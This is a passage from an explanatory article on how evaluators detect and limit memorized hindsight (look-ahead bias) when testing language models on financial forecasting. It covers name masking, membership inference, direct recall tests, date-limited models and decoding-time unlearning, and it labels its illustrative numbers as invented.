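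Restricting the agent to documents from before the forecast date would stop it from looking up the outcome, if the dates are reliable and nobody has edited the pages since. But old documents can still help it identify the company. An agent might find a 2019 article about a toolmaker that borrowed $170 million to buy a rival, identify the company as Tarrowby, and then recall what happened to it in 2020.

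## How scores change when names are hidden

Evaluators can also check a mask without asking the model to name anyone. They run the same task with names shown and with names hidden, then compare the scores. If the name "Tarrowby Tools" helps a model remember what happened in 2020, hiding the name should lower its score. KTD-FIN made this kind of comparison, using trading returns with and without tickers.

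### Why a score can fall or rise

Hiding names can lower a score even if the model had not memorized the answers. The name may have supplied legitimate context, such as the fact that a retailer was already close to bankruptcy when it announced layoffs. Masking may also have deleted a figure that any analyst would need. If the score rises instead, the names may have been distracting the model.

Comparing cases from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff helps to separate these explanations. The table gives invented accuracy scores, in percent.

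| | Names shown | Names hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 68 | 57 | 11 |
| After the cutoff | 61 | 57 | 4 |

The model can't have memorized outcomes from after the cutoff, so the 4-point gap there must come from lost context and damaged text. If these lower the score by the same amount before the cutoff, they account for 4 of the 11 points there and memorization accounts for the other 7. The evaluator can measure how much of the 4 points is due to lost context by adding the company's name on a separate line above the masked text. If the score returns to 61, the gap came from lost context about the company. If it stays at 57, the gap came from damage to the text.

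The subtraction underestimates the effect of memory if the model can still recognize companies whose names are hidden. Suppose it recognizes most of them, so that its score before the cutoff with names hidden is 62 instead of 57. The gap shrinks to 6 points, and subtracting 4 leaves only 2 for memory, although memory still adds 7 when the names are visible. The evaluator could notice the problem because the score with names hidden is 5 points higher before the cutoff than after it, but that comparison works only if the earlier and later cases are equally hard.

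### Headlines that did better without names

In an early comparison, scores rose when names were hidden. For *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They then simulated buying the shares after good news, betting against them after bad news, and closing each position about a day later. The model's training data ended in September 2021. The table shows the average daily return in hundredths of a percent.

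| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped from the web, 6,723 companies | Before the cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| | After the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters, 678 large companies | Before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| | After the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Hiding the company names raised returns in both headline collections before GPT-3.5's training cutoff, even though memory should have made the original headlines more profitable to trade on. Glasserman and Lin reason that knowing the next day's return can only help, so they conclude that the model's general knowledge of the companies must have hurt its judgment more than any memory of returns helped.

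The evidence is clearer for large companies. The improvement was statistically significant for the Thomson Reuters headlines, which cover S&P 500 companies, but only borderline for the scraped ones. The strategy was also more volatile with names hidden. Its return relative to volatility rose by about 22% for the Thomson Reuters headlines and only 4% for the scraped ones.

Glasserman and Lin attribute part of the effect to overconfidence. In the scraped headlines from before the cutoff, GPT-3.5 sometimes made a wrong recommendation when it saw the name but stayed neutral when the name was hidden. These trades lost 2.42% on average. In the reverse case, the average loss was only 0.97%, but these mistakes were 12 times as common, so their total losses were larger. Overconfidence better explains the results for the Thomson Reuters headlines, where the mistakes caused by names were both larger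 and more common than those caused by hiding them. Even there, names led to about as many additional correct recommendations as wrong ones.

### Distraction or unhelpful hindsight

Some of what Glasserman and Lin call distraction may be memory of later events, though *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for trading models, summarizes their result as an improvement from reduced distraction. One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated this as bad news for Allergan when the name was shown and good news when it was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and they fell 15%. The model may have recalled the collapse, which would have made its answer wrong for a one-day trade.

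Glasserman and Lin use "look-ahead bias" only for knowledge of what happened immediately after the news. If the term covers any knowledge of later events, the Allergan answer may be a case of look-ahead bias that made the forecast worse. So a higher score without names does not rule out hindsight.

If a general opinion about a company distracts the model, hiding names should improve returns both before and after the cutoff. It did for the Thomson Reuters headlines. For the scraped headlines, hiding names improved returns before the cutoff and hurt them afterward, which is what unhelpful hindsight would produce. But the later period covers only 314 trading days, and neither difference in that period is significant at the 5% level.

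*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) measures the influence of a name without using share prices. A model rates a description of financial results from 1 to 5, with and without the company's name, and the bias is the difference:

bias = score with name − score without name

If Tarrowby's results get a 4 with the name and a 3 without it, the bias is +1. The name changed the score, but the cause could be the model's opinion of Tarrowby or its memory of Tarrowby's later results.

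*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* tries to distinguish a model's fixed opinion of a company from its memory of particular price movements by asking which way the company's shares moved on 12 different dates. If the model is equally confident on every date, it probably has a fixed opinion. If its confidence varies, it may remember particular movements. The paper describes this measure as a heuristic, since nobody can directly observe why the model is confident.

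### Masking calls the model could not remember

Masking weakened forecasts of credit downgrades, and it also weakened the relationship between a model's scores of earnings calls and share price movements. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score 7,382 earnings calls from after its knowledge cutoff on how positive each was about the company's future value. They then measured how strongly the score was related to the share price's movement that day, after adjusting for similar stocks.

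The coefficient fell about 6%, from 2.487 for the original transcripts to 2.331 after software replaced names, numbers and dates. GPT-4o's coefficient fell about 21%, from 2.528 to 2.005.

When the researchers put the original and masked scores into the same regression, the masked score's coefficient dropped from 2.331 to 0.775. The first version describes this as a 67% loss of information, which is misleading. The two scores are closely correlated, so they share the credit in a joint regression. For standardized scores with correlation ρ, ignoring the other variables in the regression,

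joint coefficient of masked score = (b_masked − ρ × b_original) / (1 − ρ²)

where each b is a score's coefficient on its own. A later version gives ρ as 0.853 for this mask, and the formula then yields 0.77, almost exactly the reported figure. If the two scores had been equally good, with coefficients of 2.4 each, both would still have dropped to about 1.3. The joint regression does show that where the scores disagree, the original one is usually the better guide.

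Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had the model extract information about future share-price volatility, capital spending and sales growth. In each case, the score from the original transcript had a larger coefficient than the score from the masked one when both were included in the same regression.

### Which details the model needed

Numbers and the names of companies and people mattered most. The first version of the paper masked one category at a time, and hiding either numbers or these names did far more damage than hiding places. A later version left only one category visible at a time. Showing numbers, or the names of companies and executives, restored more of the lost information than showing places, but no single category restored all of it.

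Masking also changed scores slightly more for small companies and for those that few analysts follow. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model has less background knowledge about such companies and so relies more on details in the transcript. That would point to damaged text as the cause, because an obscure company's name gives the model little extra information to use. Vague language predicted a changed score better than company size did.

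In the later version, GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 call transcripts with and without masking, scored ten factors that affect a credit rating, and quoted a passage to support each score. About 41% of the loss in predictive power came from citing different evidence after masking, including evidence that disappeared altogether. The other 59% came from scoring the same evidence differently.

The two versions also differ on what a comparison across the cutoff can show. These coefficients come from the first version's regressions of share returns.

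| | Original transcript | Masked transcript | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 1.93 | 1.88 | 0.05 |
| After the cutoff | 2.51 | 2.36 | 0.15 |

If memory had helped, the scores should have predicted returns better before the cutoff, but they predicted them worse. The first version took this as evidence that look-ahead bias had little effect. The later version calls the test uninformative for returns, because the link between sentiment and returns had probably changed between the periods, and relies instead on the credit-downgrade comparison described earlier. Comparing the two gaps is somewhat safer, since a change that affects both columns equally cancels out. That comparison also shows no sign that memory helped.

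Another result in the first version is consistent with this. GPT-4o-mini could often identify the companies, but masked scores were not significantly better at explaining returns for those companies than for the ones it could not identify.

### Masking ordinary benchmarks

General benchmarks show how much masking can lower scores on tasks that depend little on remembering how a real case turned out. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) tested five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. An anonymization tool replaced names, places, products and amounts with numbered labels, and the researchers restored the original terms in the models' answers before scoring. The table gives some of the scores, where 1 is the maximum.

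| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini, original / masked | Llama 3.1 8B, original / masked | Qwen2.5 72B, original / masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answering from supplied documents) | 0.80 / 0.32 | 0.69 / 0.34 | 0.82 / 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.61 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.73 |
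| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.74 |

Some of the masked questions no longer made sense. In a question about solar eclipses, the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels, and the model picked the wrong answer. Another question gave two exchange rates and asked whether the euro had risen, which was impossible to answer because the tool had hidden both rates.

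Damage to the input can also raise a score. In a medical question, the tool replaced three of the four answer options with product labels, and the model switched from a wrong answer to one scored as correct. Deußer and colleagues suggest that scores on TruthfulQA rose because the original names had triggered false associations. That would be a distraction effect, but the masked TruthfulQA inputs averaged about 13 labels each, so altered questions or answer options may also have contributed.

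Scores also depend on how names are masked. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each person or place had its own label, 0.58 when the labels gave only a category such as "city", and 0.52 when every entity became the same blank, so that a reader couldn't tell who did what. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no consistent difference. Differences of a few points may be noise, since the model scored 0.70 on the unmasked MUSR questions in one experiment and 0.73 in another.

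Masking lowered the strongest models' scores the most. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen2.5 72B lost 6.9 points and the much weaker Teuken 7B lost 2.3. Deußer and colleagues infer that capable models rely more on specific names and details. But Teuken's scores had less room to fall, because even without masking it scored zero on one benchmark and almost zero on another.

### Disguising familiar tables

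A comparison between familiar and new data can separate memory from damage without relying on dates within one dataset. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, first tested which public tables GPT-4 could reproduce. One was the passenger list of the *Titanic*, a standard exercise in which a model predicts who survived. The researchers then gave GPT-4 20 examples from a table and asked it to predict the outcome for other rows. They repeated the test with three disguises:

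- **Perturbed:** They changed digits slightly and defaced names and identifiers, but still told the model which dataset it was.
- **Reworded:** They also renamed the columns, rounded the numbers and no longer named the dataset.
- **Abstract:** They replaced the column names with labels such as X1 and rescaled every number.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent. ACS Income and FICO were not freely available online when OpenAI collected the original GPT-4 training data, and the model showed no sign of having memorized their rows.

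| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Reworded | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (public) | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Diabetes (public) | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| Adult (public) | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| ACS Income (new) | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| FICO (new) | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 |

On the *Titanic* data, removing names and altering digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 14 points, bringing it close to the 79–80% that ordinary statistical models achieved. Rewording the five memorized datasets lowered accuracy by about six points on average. Accuracy didn't fall comparably on the new datasets, so memory is the most likely explanation. The abstract version lowered accuracy on both familiar and new data because it removed legitimate context. A model can use its general knowledge of age and education to predict income, but not when those features are labeled X1 and X2.

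Accuracy did not always fall much when a public dataset was perturbed. On Adult, a set of census records, it barely changed, and GPT-4 could reproduce only the opening rows. On Diabetes, accuracy fell by only one point, even though GPT-4 could also reproduce rows from the middle of the table. GPT-4 scored 74% on the original Diabetes data, below the 78% of a simple statistical model, so it was evidently not looking up the answers. The small drop on Diabetes indicates that memory added little to the score, but it does not show that the model hadn't memorized the data.

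### When a small gap is good evidence

Hiding names can also make almost no difference because the mask doesn't hide anything. In *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, Kim and Lim (2026) had the open model Qwen3.5-122B score 41,640 analyst reports on ten topics, such as earnings growth and valuation. A statistical model then used the scores to infer whether the analyst had raised or cut the target price for the shares. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.860 with nothing masked, 0.860 with the company's name hidden, and 0.859 with target prices hidden too.

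The company mask removed the name and ticker but left most other details. One masked report still mentions expected revenue growth of 63.85%, strong demand for computing and an upcoming "GTC keynote". GTC is Nvidia's conference, so a model could easily recognize the company. If it did, it could use the same memorized information with or without the name, and the gap between masked and unmasked scores would be close to zero however much it relied on that information. Kim and Lim conclude only that overall performance does not depend strongly on the details they removed, and warn that masking may still affect individual scores.

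A simple formula shows how recognition behind the mask hides the effect of memory. Let M be the number of points that memory adds when names are visible, and h the share of that benefit that remains when they are hidden. Let C be the cost of lost context and damaged text, and D the cost of distraction. Then

gap = (1 − h) × M + C − D

GPT-4o named 66% of large companies from their masked opening statements. If h were also 66% and memory added 10 points, only 3.4 of those points would appear in the gap. If C were 1 and D were 4, the gap would shrink to 0.4 points, and an evaluator might conclude that memory had no effect.

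An average over several models can hide large changes too. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* had eleven small models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using data from 2010 to 2020. Masking lowered their average Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, only from 0.34 to 0.30, but individual changes ranged from −0.53 to +0.23, with seven models improving and four getting worse. Each model ran once per condition with some randomness, so part of this variation is noise. Masking also lowered the average correlation between the models' ranking on this data and their ranking in 2025, after their training had ended, from 0.78 to 0.55. If masking had removed only memory, the correlation should have risen.

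A small gap is good evidence against a large memory effect if the model rarely recognizes the masked items and the identification test could have detected recognition. If the model recognizes 5% of the masked items (h = 5%), a 10-point memory effect would add 9.5 points to the gap, and only a large distraction effect could hide that. Evaluators can check for distraction by repeating the comparison on items from after the training cutoff, where distraction should continue. They also need enough items. With 1,000 items, if masking changes 10% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the gap has a margin of error of about two points.

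Evaluators can learn more by splitting the items by whether the model identified the masked company. If it did, it can use what it remembers about the company with or without the name, so the gap between the two scores should come mostly from context, damage and distraction. If it didn't, showing the name may also help it remember the outcome. Suppose the gap is 2 points for the identified companies and 9 for the others. The extra 7 points would suggest that names help the model remember useful information, although the identified companies are probably more famous and may differ in other ways.

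## Evidence about what the model saw in training

Comparing a model's scores with and without names can miss memorized information that the model still uses when the names are hidden. Evaluators can look for memorization more directly by estimating what the model learned in training and checking whether it scores higher where it learned more. They can also test on events from after the training data ends, or use models that never learned the outcomes.

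### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a text was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it learns from, so a text that the model predicts unusually well is more likely to have been in that data.

Some texts, however, are easy for any model to predict. Min-K% Prob, a common method, accounts for this by averaging the log probabilities of only the k% of tokens that the model rated least likely (as described in *EL-MIA*; Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025). A model can predict words such as "to" and "a" in almost any sentence, but it can rarely predict an unusual name or an exact figure unless it has seen the text. A higher average therefore suggests that the text was in the training data.

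For example, if the sentence "In 2019 Tarrowby borrowed $170 million to buy a rival" has ten tokens and k is 20, only the two least likely count. The probabilities below are invented.

| Version scored | Two least likely tokens | Probabilities | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which the model has seen | Tarrowby, $170 | 0.05, 0.10 | −2.65 |
| Original, which the model has not seen | Tarrowby, $170 | 0.0001, 0.002 | −7.71 |
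| Blinded version of a text the model has seen | Company_1, number_a | 0.001, 0.002 | −6.56 |

This test doesn't work on masked text because masking changes the string. The model never saw "Company_1" in that sentence, so the masked version scores almost as low as an unfamiliar text, even though the model has read the original. The evaluator could score the original instead, but a high score would show only that the model had seen the 2019 filing, not that it can recognize the masked filing or that it also learned Tarrowby's 2020 results from another document.

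Closed models are also hard to test because, according to *NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026), their developers do not provide the token probabilities that standard membership tests need. OpenAI is a partial exception, since Gao and colleagues point out that it can return probabilities for tokens that its models generate. But Min-K% Prob needs probabilities for the tokens of a text that the evaluator supplies.

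Membership tests can also look more accurate than they are. Researchers measure accuracy on texts that the model has seen and texts that it hasn't, and the unseen texts are often newer or about different topics. A rule such as "any text that mentions 2026 is unseen" could then score well without using the model. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found this problem on nine published datasets, where methods that never queried the model beat the best membership tests. It also cites a study that found that membership tests do little better than chance on the training data of language models.

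### A failed filter for trading signals

Roy and colleagues tried to use membership inference to remove memorized forecasts from a trading strategy. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, reported that this raised the strategy's Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11. The second version withdraws that result. The researchers had charged trading costs to the comparison strategies but not to their own. They had also treated dates about 21 days apart as consecutive, which inflated every Sharpe ratio roughly 4.5-fold. In 57% of cases, their filter had removed nothing. After the corrections, dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter based on memorization. The study covered 277 trading days, which was too few to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers estimate that they would have needed 862.

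The test of the membership scores matters more to evaluators. The researchers gave seven open models 42,800 prompts about 50 large American companies, dated from January 2019 to June 2024, and applied five membership methods. They counted a date as "seen" if it fell before a model's training cutoff. A combined score that included the distance between the date and the cutoff separated seen from unseen dates perfectly, but only because the researchers had used the same cutoff to label the dates.

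A better test holds the date fixed. The seven models had different cutoffs, so for many dates some models had seen text from the period and others had not. The raw scores distinguished these two groups with an accuracy of between 0.64 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But some models produce higher scores than others on every text. Adjusting for this reduced accuracy to between 0.487 and 0.537, so the raw scores had mostly reflected general differences between the models.

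Scores within a single model did no better, and five of the seven models were below chance. One model appeared to reach 0.93, but its score fell to 0.38 when the researchers used only dates close to its cutoff, where gradual changes over time have less influence.

These results are a strong reason not to trust an unadjusted membership score in finance. They are weaker evidence that the methods cannot detect memorization, because the largest model had only 7 billion parameters. A model that small may have learned nothing about a particular stock on a particular day, even a day before its cutoff, which would leave little memorization to detect.

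### Testing one name at a time

Satvaty and colleagues study whether a model saw a particular name in a particular sentence, a narrower question that is closer to an evaluator's concern. They trained open models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters on texts containing names, phone numbers and other personal details. They then replaced one detail in each text with another of the same type and checked whether membership methods could tell the original from the altered version. Existing methods, including Min-K% Prob, had limited success.

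The researchers proposed comparing the true name with similar alternatives:

score = ln P(name | text) − ln (average P(alternative | text))

Suppose a model gives "Tarrowby" a probability of 0.02 as the name that belongs in a blinded filing, and gives five other toolmakers an average probability of 0.001. The score is the natural log of the ratio, ln 20, or about 3. An evaluator with access to the probabilities could detect a link to Tarrowby from this score even if the model would never produce the name. A famous name can be a likely guess for any filing, so the name should also score higher on its own company's filings than on those of other companies.

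Satvaty and colleagues found that fairly simple methods like this one reveal which details a model was trained on. But their models had just been trained on the same sentences four times. The method would probably be less sensitive with a commercial model, which may have been trained on a filing only once, among trillions of tokens.

### Are forecasts better where the model remembers more?

Gao and colleagues' test does not require knowing which texts were in the training data. Its measure of exposure is L, the strength of Llama-3.3-70B's memory for a company and date, which runs from 0 to 1 and comes from questions like the one about Kodak. In a separate prompt, the model reads a headline and makes a forecast, F, which is 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The researchers then fit

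next-day return = a × F + b × L + c × (F × L) + company and date effects

A positive c means that forecasts are more strongly related to returns where exposure is higher, which the researchers treat as a sign of memory.

The main sample has 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. When exposure was zero, the next day's return was 0.141 percentage points higher for good news than for neutral news. With full exposure, the difference was about 0.30 points. This increase of 0.162 points was clearly significant.

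The second sample has 106,994 earnings calls by 3,920 companies from 2006 to 2020, and the outcome is capital spending two quarters later. The estimate of c was barely significant (t = 2.01). Exposure was below 0.2 for 96% of the calls and above 0.5 for 2%, so the result may depend on a small part of the data.

The exposure measure seems to capture memory. Without seeing a headline, the model recalled a direction that predicted returns in the half of the sample with higher exposure but not in the other half. Exposure also fell sharply at the training cutoff and stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024.

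That collapse weakens another part of the evidence. Gao and colleagues repeated the regression on data from after the cutoff, found no significant c, and took this as confirmation that memory had produced the earlier result. But exposure was almost exactly zero in every case. With so little variation, the regression would probably have found no significant c even if something other than memory had produced that result.

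Volatility is another possible explanation. Average exposure to the headline returns peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far. In a volatile year, a correct forecast goes with a larger return whether or not the model remembers anything, and the date effects remove only the average return on each day. Dividing each return by the stock's recent volatility would help separate this explanation from memorization.

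The test could be especially useful for blinded inputs because it does not require the model to name anyone. The evaluator would measure exposure with the name and date visible, but collect the forecasts from blinded text. If c stayed above zero, the model might be drawing on memory despite the blinding. If c were positive with names visible and close to zero with them hidden, the blinding would probably be working.

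Gao and colleagues left the names in, so they did not run this version. They argue that masking is ineffective because it leaves the contamination in place, but their equation does not show this. If a model fails to recognize a company, it may be unable to use what it remembers, and their γ, the model's tendency to use its memory, would then be zero for that input.

### What models recall when asked directly

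The simplest way to measure what a model remembers is to ask it for the facts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value. Its average error for monthly unemployment was 0.03 percentage points for 1990 to September 2023, and 0.26 points for the 17 months after its training cutoff. For inflation, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.38 points between the same periods. For the daily close of the S&P 500, the average error was 0.6% before the cutoff and 17% after it.

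Dates are also easy for the model to recover. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date. It identified the right month and year for 90% of the days before its training cutoff and the exact date for 47%, compared with 21% and 8% for days after the cutoff. Removing the date from a prompt therefore does very little to hide it if the day's news remains.

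Adding context can make recall look better than it is. When the researchers also supplied the two previous days' closing values, GPT-4o's error for the S&P 500 was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The index usually moves little from one day to the next, so repeating the previous day's value would give a similarly close answer. The direction of the move is a better sign of recall, and GPT-4o got it right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

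Recall differs between models and between series. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled quarterly unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many short-term swings in GDP and industrial production. The model also seemed to blend first estimates of GDP with later revisions, and showed signs of mixing in values from later quarters. A forecast can therefore reflect later data even if it doesn't match any published figure.

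Kotawala tested more recent models on the American stock market's monthly return above that of a risk-free investment. Claude Opus 4.7's answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, and 60% of its answers were within a quarter of a percentage point. The correlation for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.57. All of the models did much worse on five less famous series from the same data library.

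An evaluator who only asks a model for a number can also miss what the model learned in training. Kotawala trained a small open model on an invented monthly series in which each value appeared five times. When the model answered freely, its answers were almost unrelated to the true values. But when Kotawala compared the probabilities it assigned to candidate values, the true value ranked first 67% of the time, against 20% by chance.

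Such memories can affect a model's judgments even when it is not asked for a number. Kotawala told Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the month and asked how positive the mood of the stock market was. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the market's actual return. It must have used knowledge from training, since the prompt contained no other information about the market.

Kotawala reports that the correlation fell to 0.02 after removing the part of the scores that the model's recalled returns could explain. This result adds little evidence, because the recalled returns were nearly identical to the true ones, so removing the effect of one mostly removes the effect of the other.

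### Telling a model to forget

GPT-4o's 98% accuracy on GDP growth despite a false cutoff depended on where the cutoff instruction appeared. Lopez-Lira and colleagues got that result with the instruction only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. They also tried putting it in the user's message, and in both places. The table shows how often GPT-4o correctly judged whether growth was above 2.5% in quarters after the false cutoff of 2010.

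| Place of the instruction | Answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 67% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69% |

Putting the instruction in the user's message made GPT-4o refuse most of the questions and make more mistakes on the rest. By the non-identification argument, we cannot infer from this what a model without the later data would have answered.

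The instruction was less effective for share prices. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked the model for each day's S&P 500 close and told it, in the user's message, not to use anything it knew from after the previous day. This raised its average error only from 0.6% to 0.8%.

An instruction not to reveal a memory can work much better. Kotawala used a one-line system prompt to discourage two Claude models from giving market returns from memory, then added phrases meant to get around it. The models gave a number in only one of 480 attempts. But last year's return can still influence a model's forecast even if the model does not state it, and Kotawala accepts that such prompts do not solve the problem for evaluations.

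### Testing on later events

Events from after the knowledge cutoff are the cleanest control. If a model's accuracy on blinded cases is the same before and after the cutoff, and the cases are equally hard, memory probably contributed little. The main cost is the number of cases needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, using the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

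n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Accuracy before and after | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 58% | about 9,500 |
| 60% and 55% | about 1,500 |
| 60% and 50% | about 385 |

If the earlier group is so large that its accuracy is practically certain, the later group needs only about half as many cases, but detecting a two-point drop still takes about 4,800 cases in the later group.

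The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but companies in the same year share a business cycle. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 3,000 companies in one year, and the correctness of its answers for any two companies has a correlation of just 0.01. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 2,999 × 0.01, or about 31, which leaves the equivalent of fewer than 100 independent cases. The fiscal 2023 test of GPT-4 Turbo has this weakness.

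Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a small sample from after the cutoff is not a valid check on results from before it. They argue that a later sample large enough to be informative should be the main result. That is good advice, but a small sample can still rule out a large effect. With 400 independent cases, the margin of error is about five percentage points, small enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 83% to 50%. The evaluator should report the largest drop that the data cannot rule out, instead of stating only that the scores were similar.

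The later sample also shrinks with every new model. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of companies' financial results extends to about June 2026, so by December 2026 an evaluator can test it on only one or two quarters of later results.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (January 2026) shows how hard the comparison is with little data. AI agents traded five large technology stocks over two six-month periods, one in 2021 that the ordinary models' training data covered and one in late 2024 that it mostly did not. Holding the stocks earned about 25% in both periods. The table shows each strategy's return relative to that, in percentage points.

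| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, trained on data up to January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |

All three ordinary models lost most or all of their advantage, as they would if they had relied on memorized information about 2021. Pitinf-Large, a commercial model trained on data from neither period, did about equally well in both. But the simple rule of buying recent losers, which involves no memorization, also did 10.8 points worse in 2024. With five stocks and monthly trading decisions, some of the models' decline could be due to luck or a change in the market. *Look-Ahead-Bench* describes itself as a proof of concept and calls for at least 20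 to 30 stocks and more periods.

The paper also concludes that larger ordinary models do worse on new data because they rely too much on what they memorized. Its own results don't support this well, since the larger Llama model beat the smaller one in 2024 by more than seven points.

### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text from before 2019 cannot have learned what happened to Tarrowby in 2020. Such models are less capable, and Crane and colleagues note that they are much smaller than commercial ones. Gao and colleagues cite a comparatively large one, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) point out that, besides the expense, there may not be enough old text to train an equally capable model, because modern models are trained on trillions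 of tokens, many of them collected recently.

Date-limited models may lose little ability on simple tasks. Roy and colleagues report that He and colleagues (2025) used such models to predict next-day returns from news and obtained Sharpe ratios comparable to that of a much larger ordinary model. He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting. The difference in ability would probably be larger on a task that requires long chains of reasoning about accounts.

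### Suppressing recall as the model answers

Merchant and Levy leave the large model unchanged and adjust its probabilities as it writes. They train one small model on the information to forget and another on the information to keep. For each possible next token, the adjusted probability is proportional to

P × (q / p)^α

P is the large model's probability, p is the probability from the small model trained on the information to forget, q is the probability from the other small model, and α sets the strength of the correction.

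Suppose the large model predicts Tarrowby's earnings, giving "fall" a probability of 90% and "rise" 10%. The small model trained on later news gives 80% and 20%, while the one trained on earlier news gives 50% each. With α at 1, the adjusted probability of "fall" is 69%. With α at 2, it is 36%, so the forecast changes to "rise". Nobody knows what the large model would have answered without hindsight, so it is hard to tell which correction is right.

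The researchers tested the method on Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, using 4-billion-parameter versions as the small models. With the method, the large model named significantly fewer of the company takeovers they wanted it to forget, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell by almost nothing. Running both small models adds about 30% to the computation. Much simpler word-frequency models, which need almost no computation, also worked on a general unlearning benchmark.

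The method is sensitive to format. If the large model starts a numbered list and a small model assigns more probability to a different layout, the correction can be mostly noise. The correction can remove only what the small model trained on later news has learned. If that model learned nothing about Tarrowby, p and q will be about equal and the correction will leave the large model's memory of Tarrowby almost unchanged. The evaluator also needs access to the large model's probabilities during generation, which rules out most closed models.

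### Training on anonymized text

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) masked the training data instead of the test. They replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other entities with labels, trained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on the result, and compared them with otherwise identical models trained on the original text.

One pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models answered factual questions from two benchmarks without any supporting text. The model trained on anonymized text averaged 2.9%, and the ordinary one averaged 34.1%. The anonymized model could still use information it was given. When both models received the relevant passage, it scored higher on both benchmarks, with 48.5% against 43.2% on one and 59.8% against 55.9% on the other.

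The 2.9% figure probably understates what the model knows. Cohen and colleagues' standard procedure also replaces the names in the questions, and no model could identify PERSON1's birthplace without a passage about PERSON1. A low score on such questions shows that the whole system cannot retrieve the facts, but not how much of that failure is due to training.

Models of this kind could still have hindsight in a financial test. The researchers kept numbers and dates in the training text because removing them would have made it harder to understand, and their anonymization software missed 10% to 13% of the names. A model could therefore learn that airlines lost money in 2020 without knowing any airline's name. If a later filing printed Tarrowby's total assets of 1,800 and 1,880 together with the figures that followed, the model could learn those figures too.

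The largest training run used 20 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what commercial models use. The researchers also trained each model further on every benchmark before testing it. Nobody has shown that the approach works at the scale of a leading model. The approach also removes legitimate background knowledge, such as which of Tarrowby's competitors was struggling.
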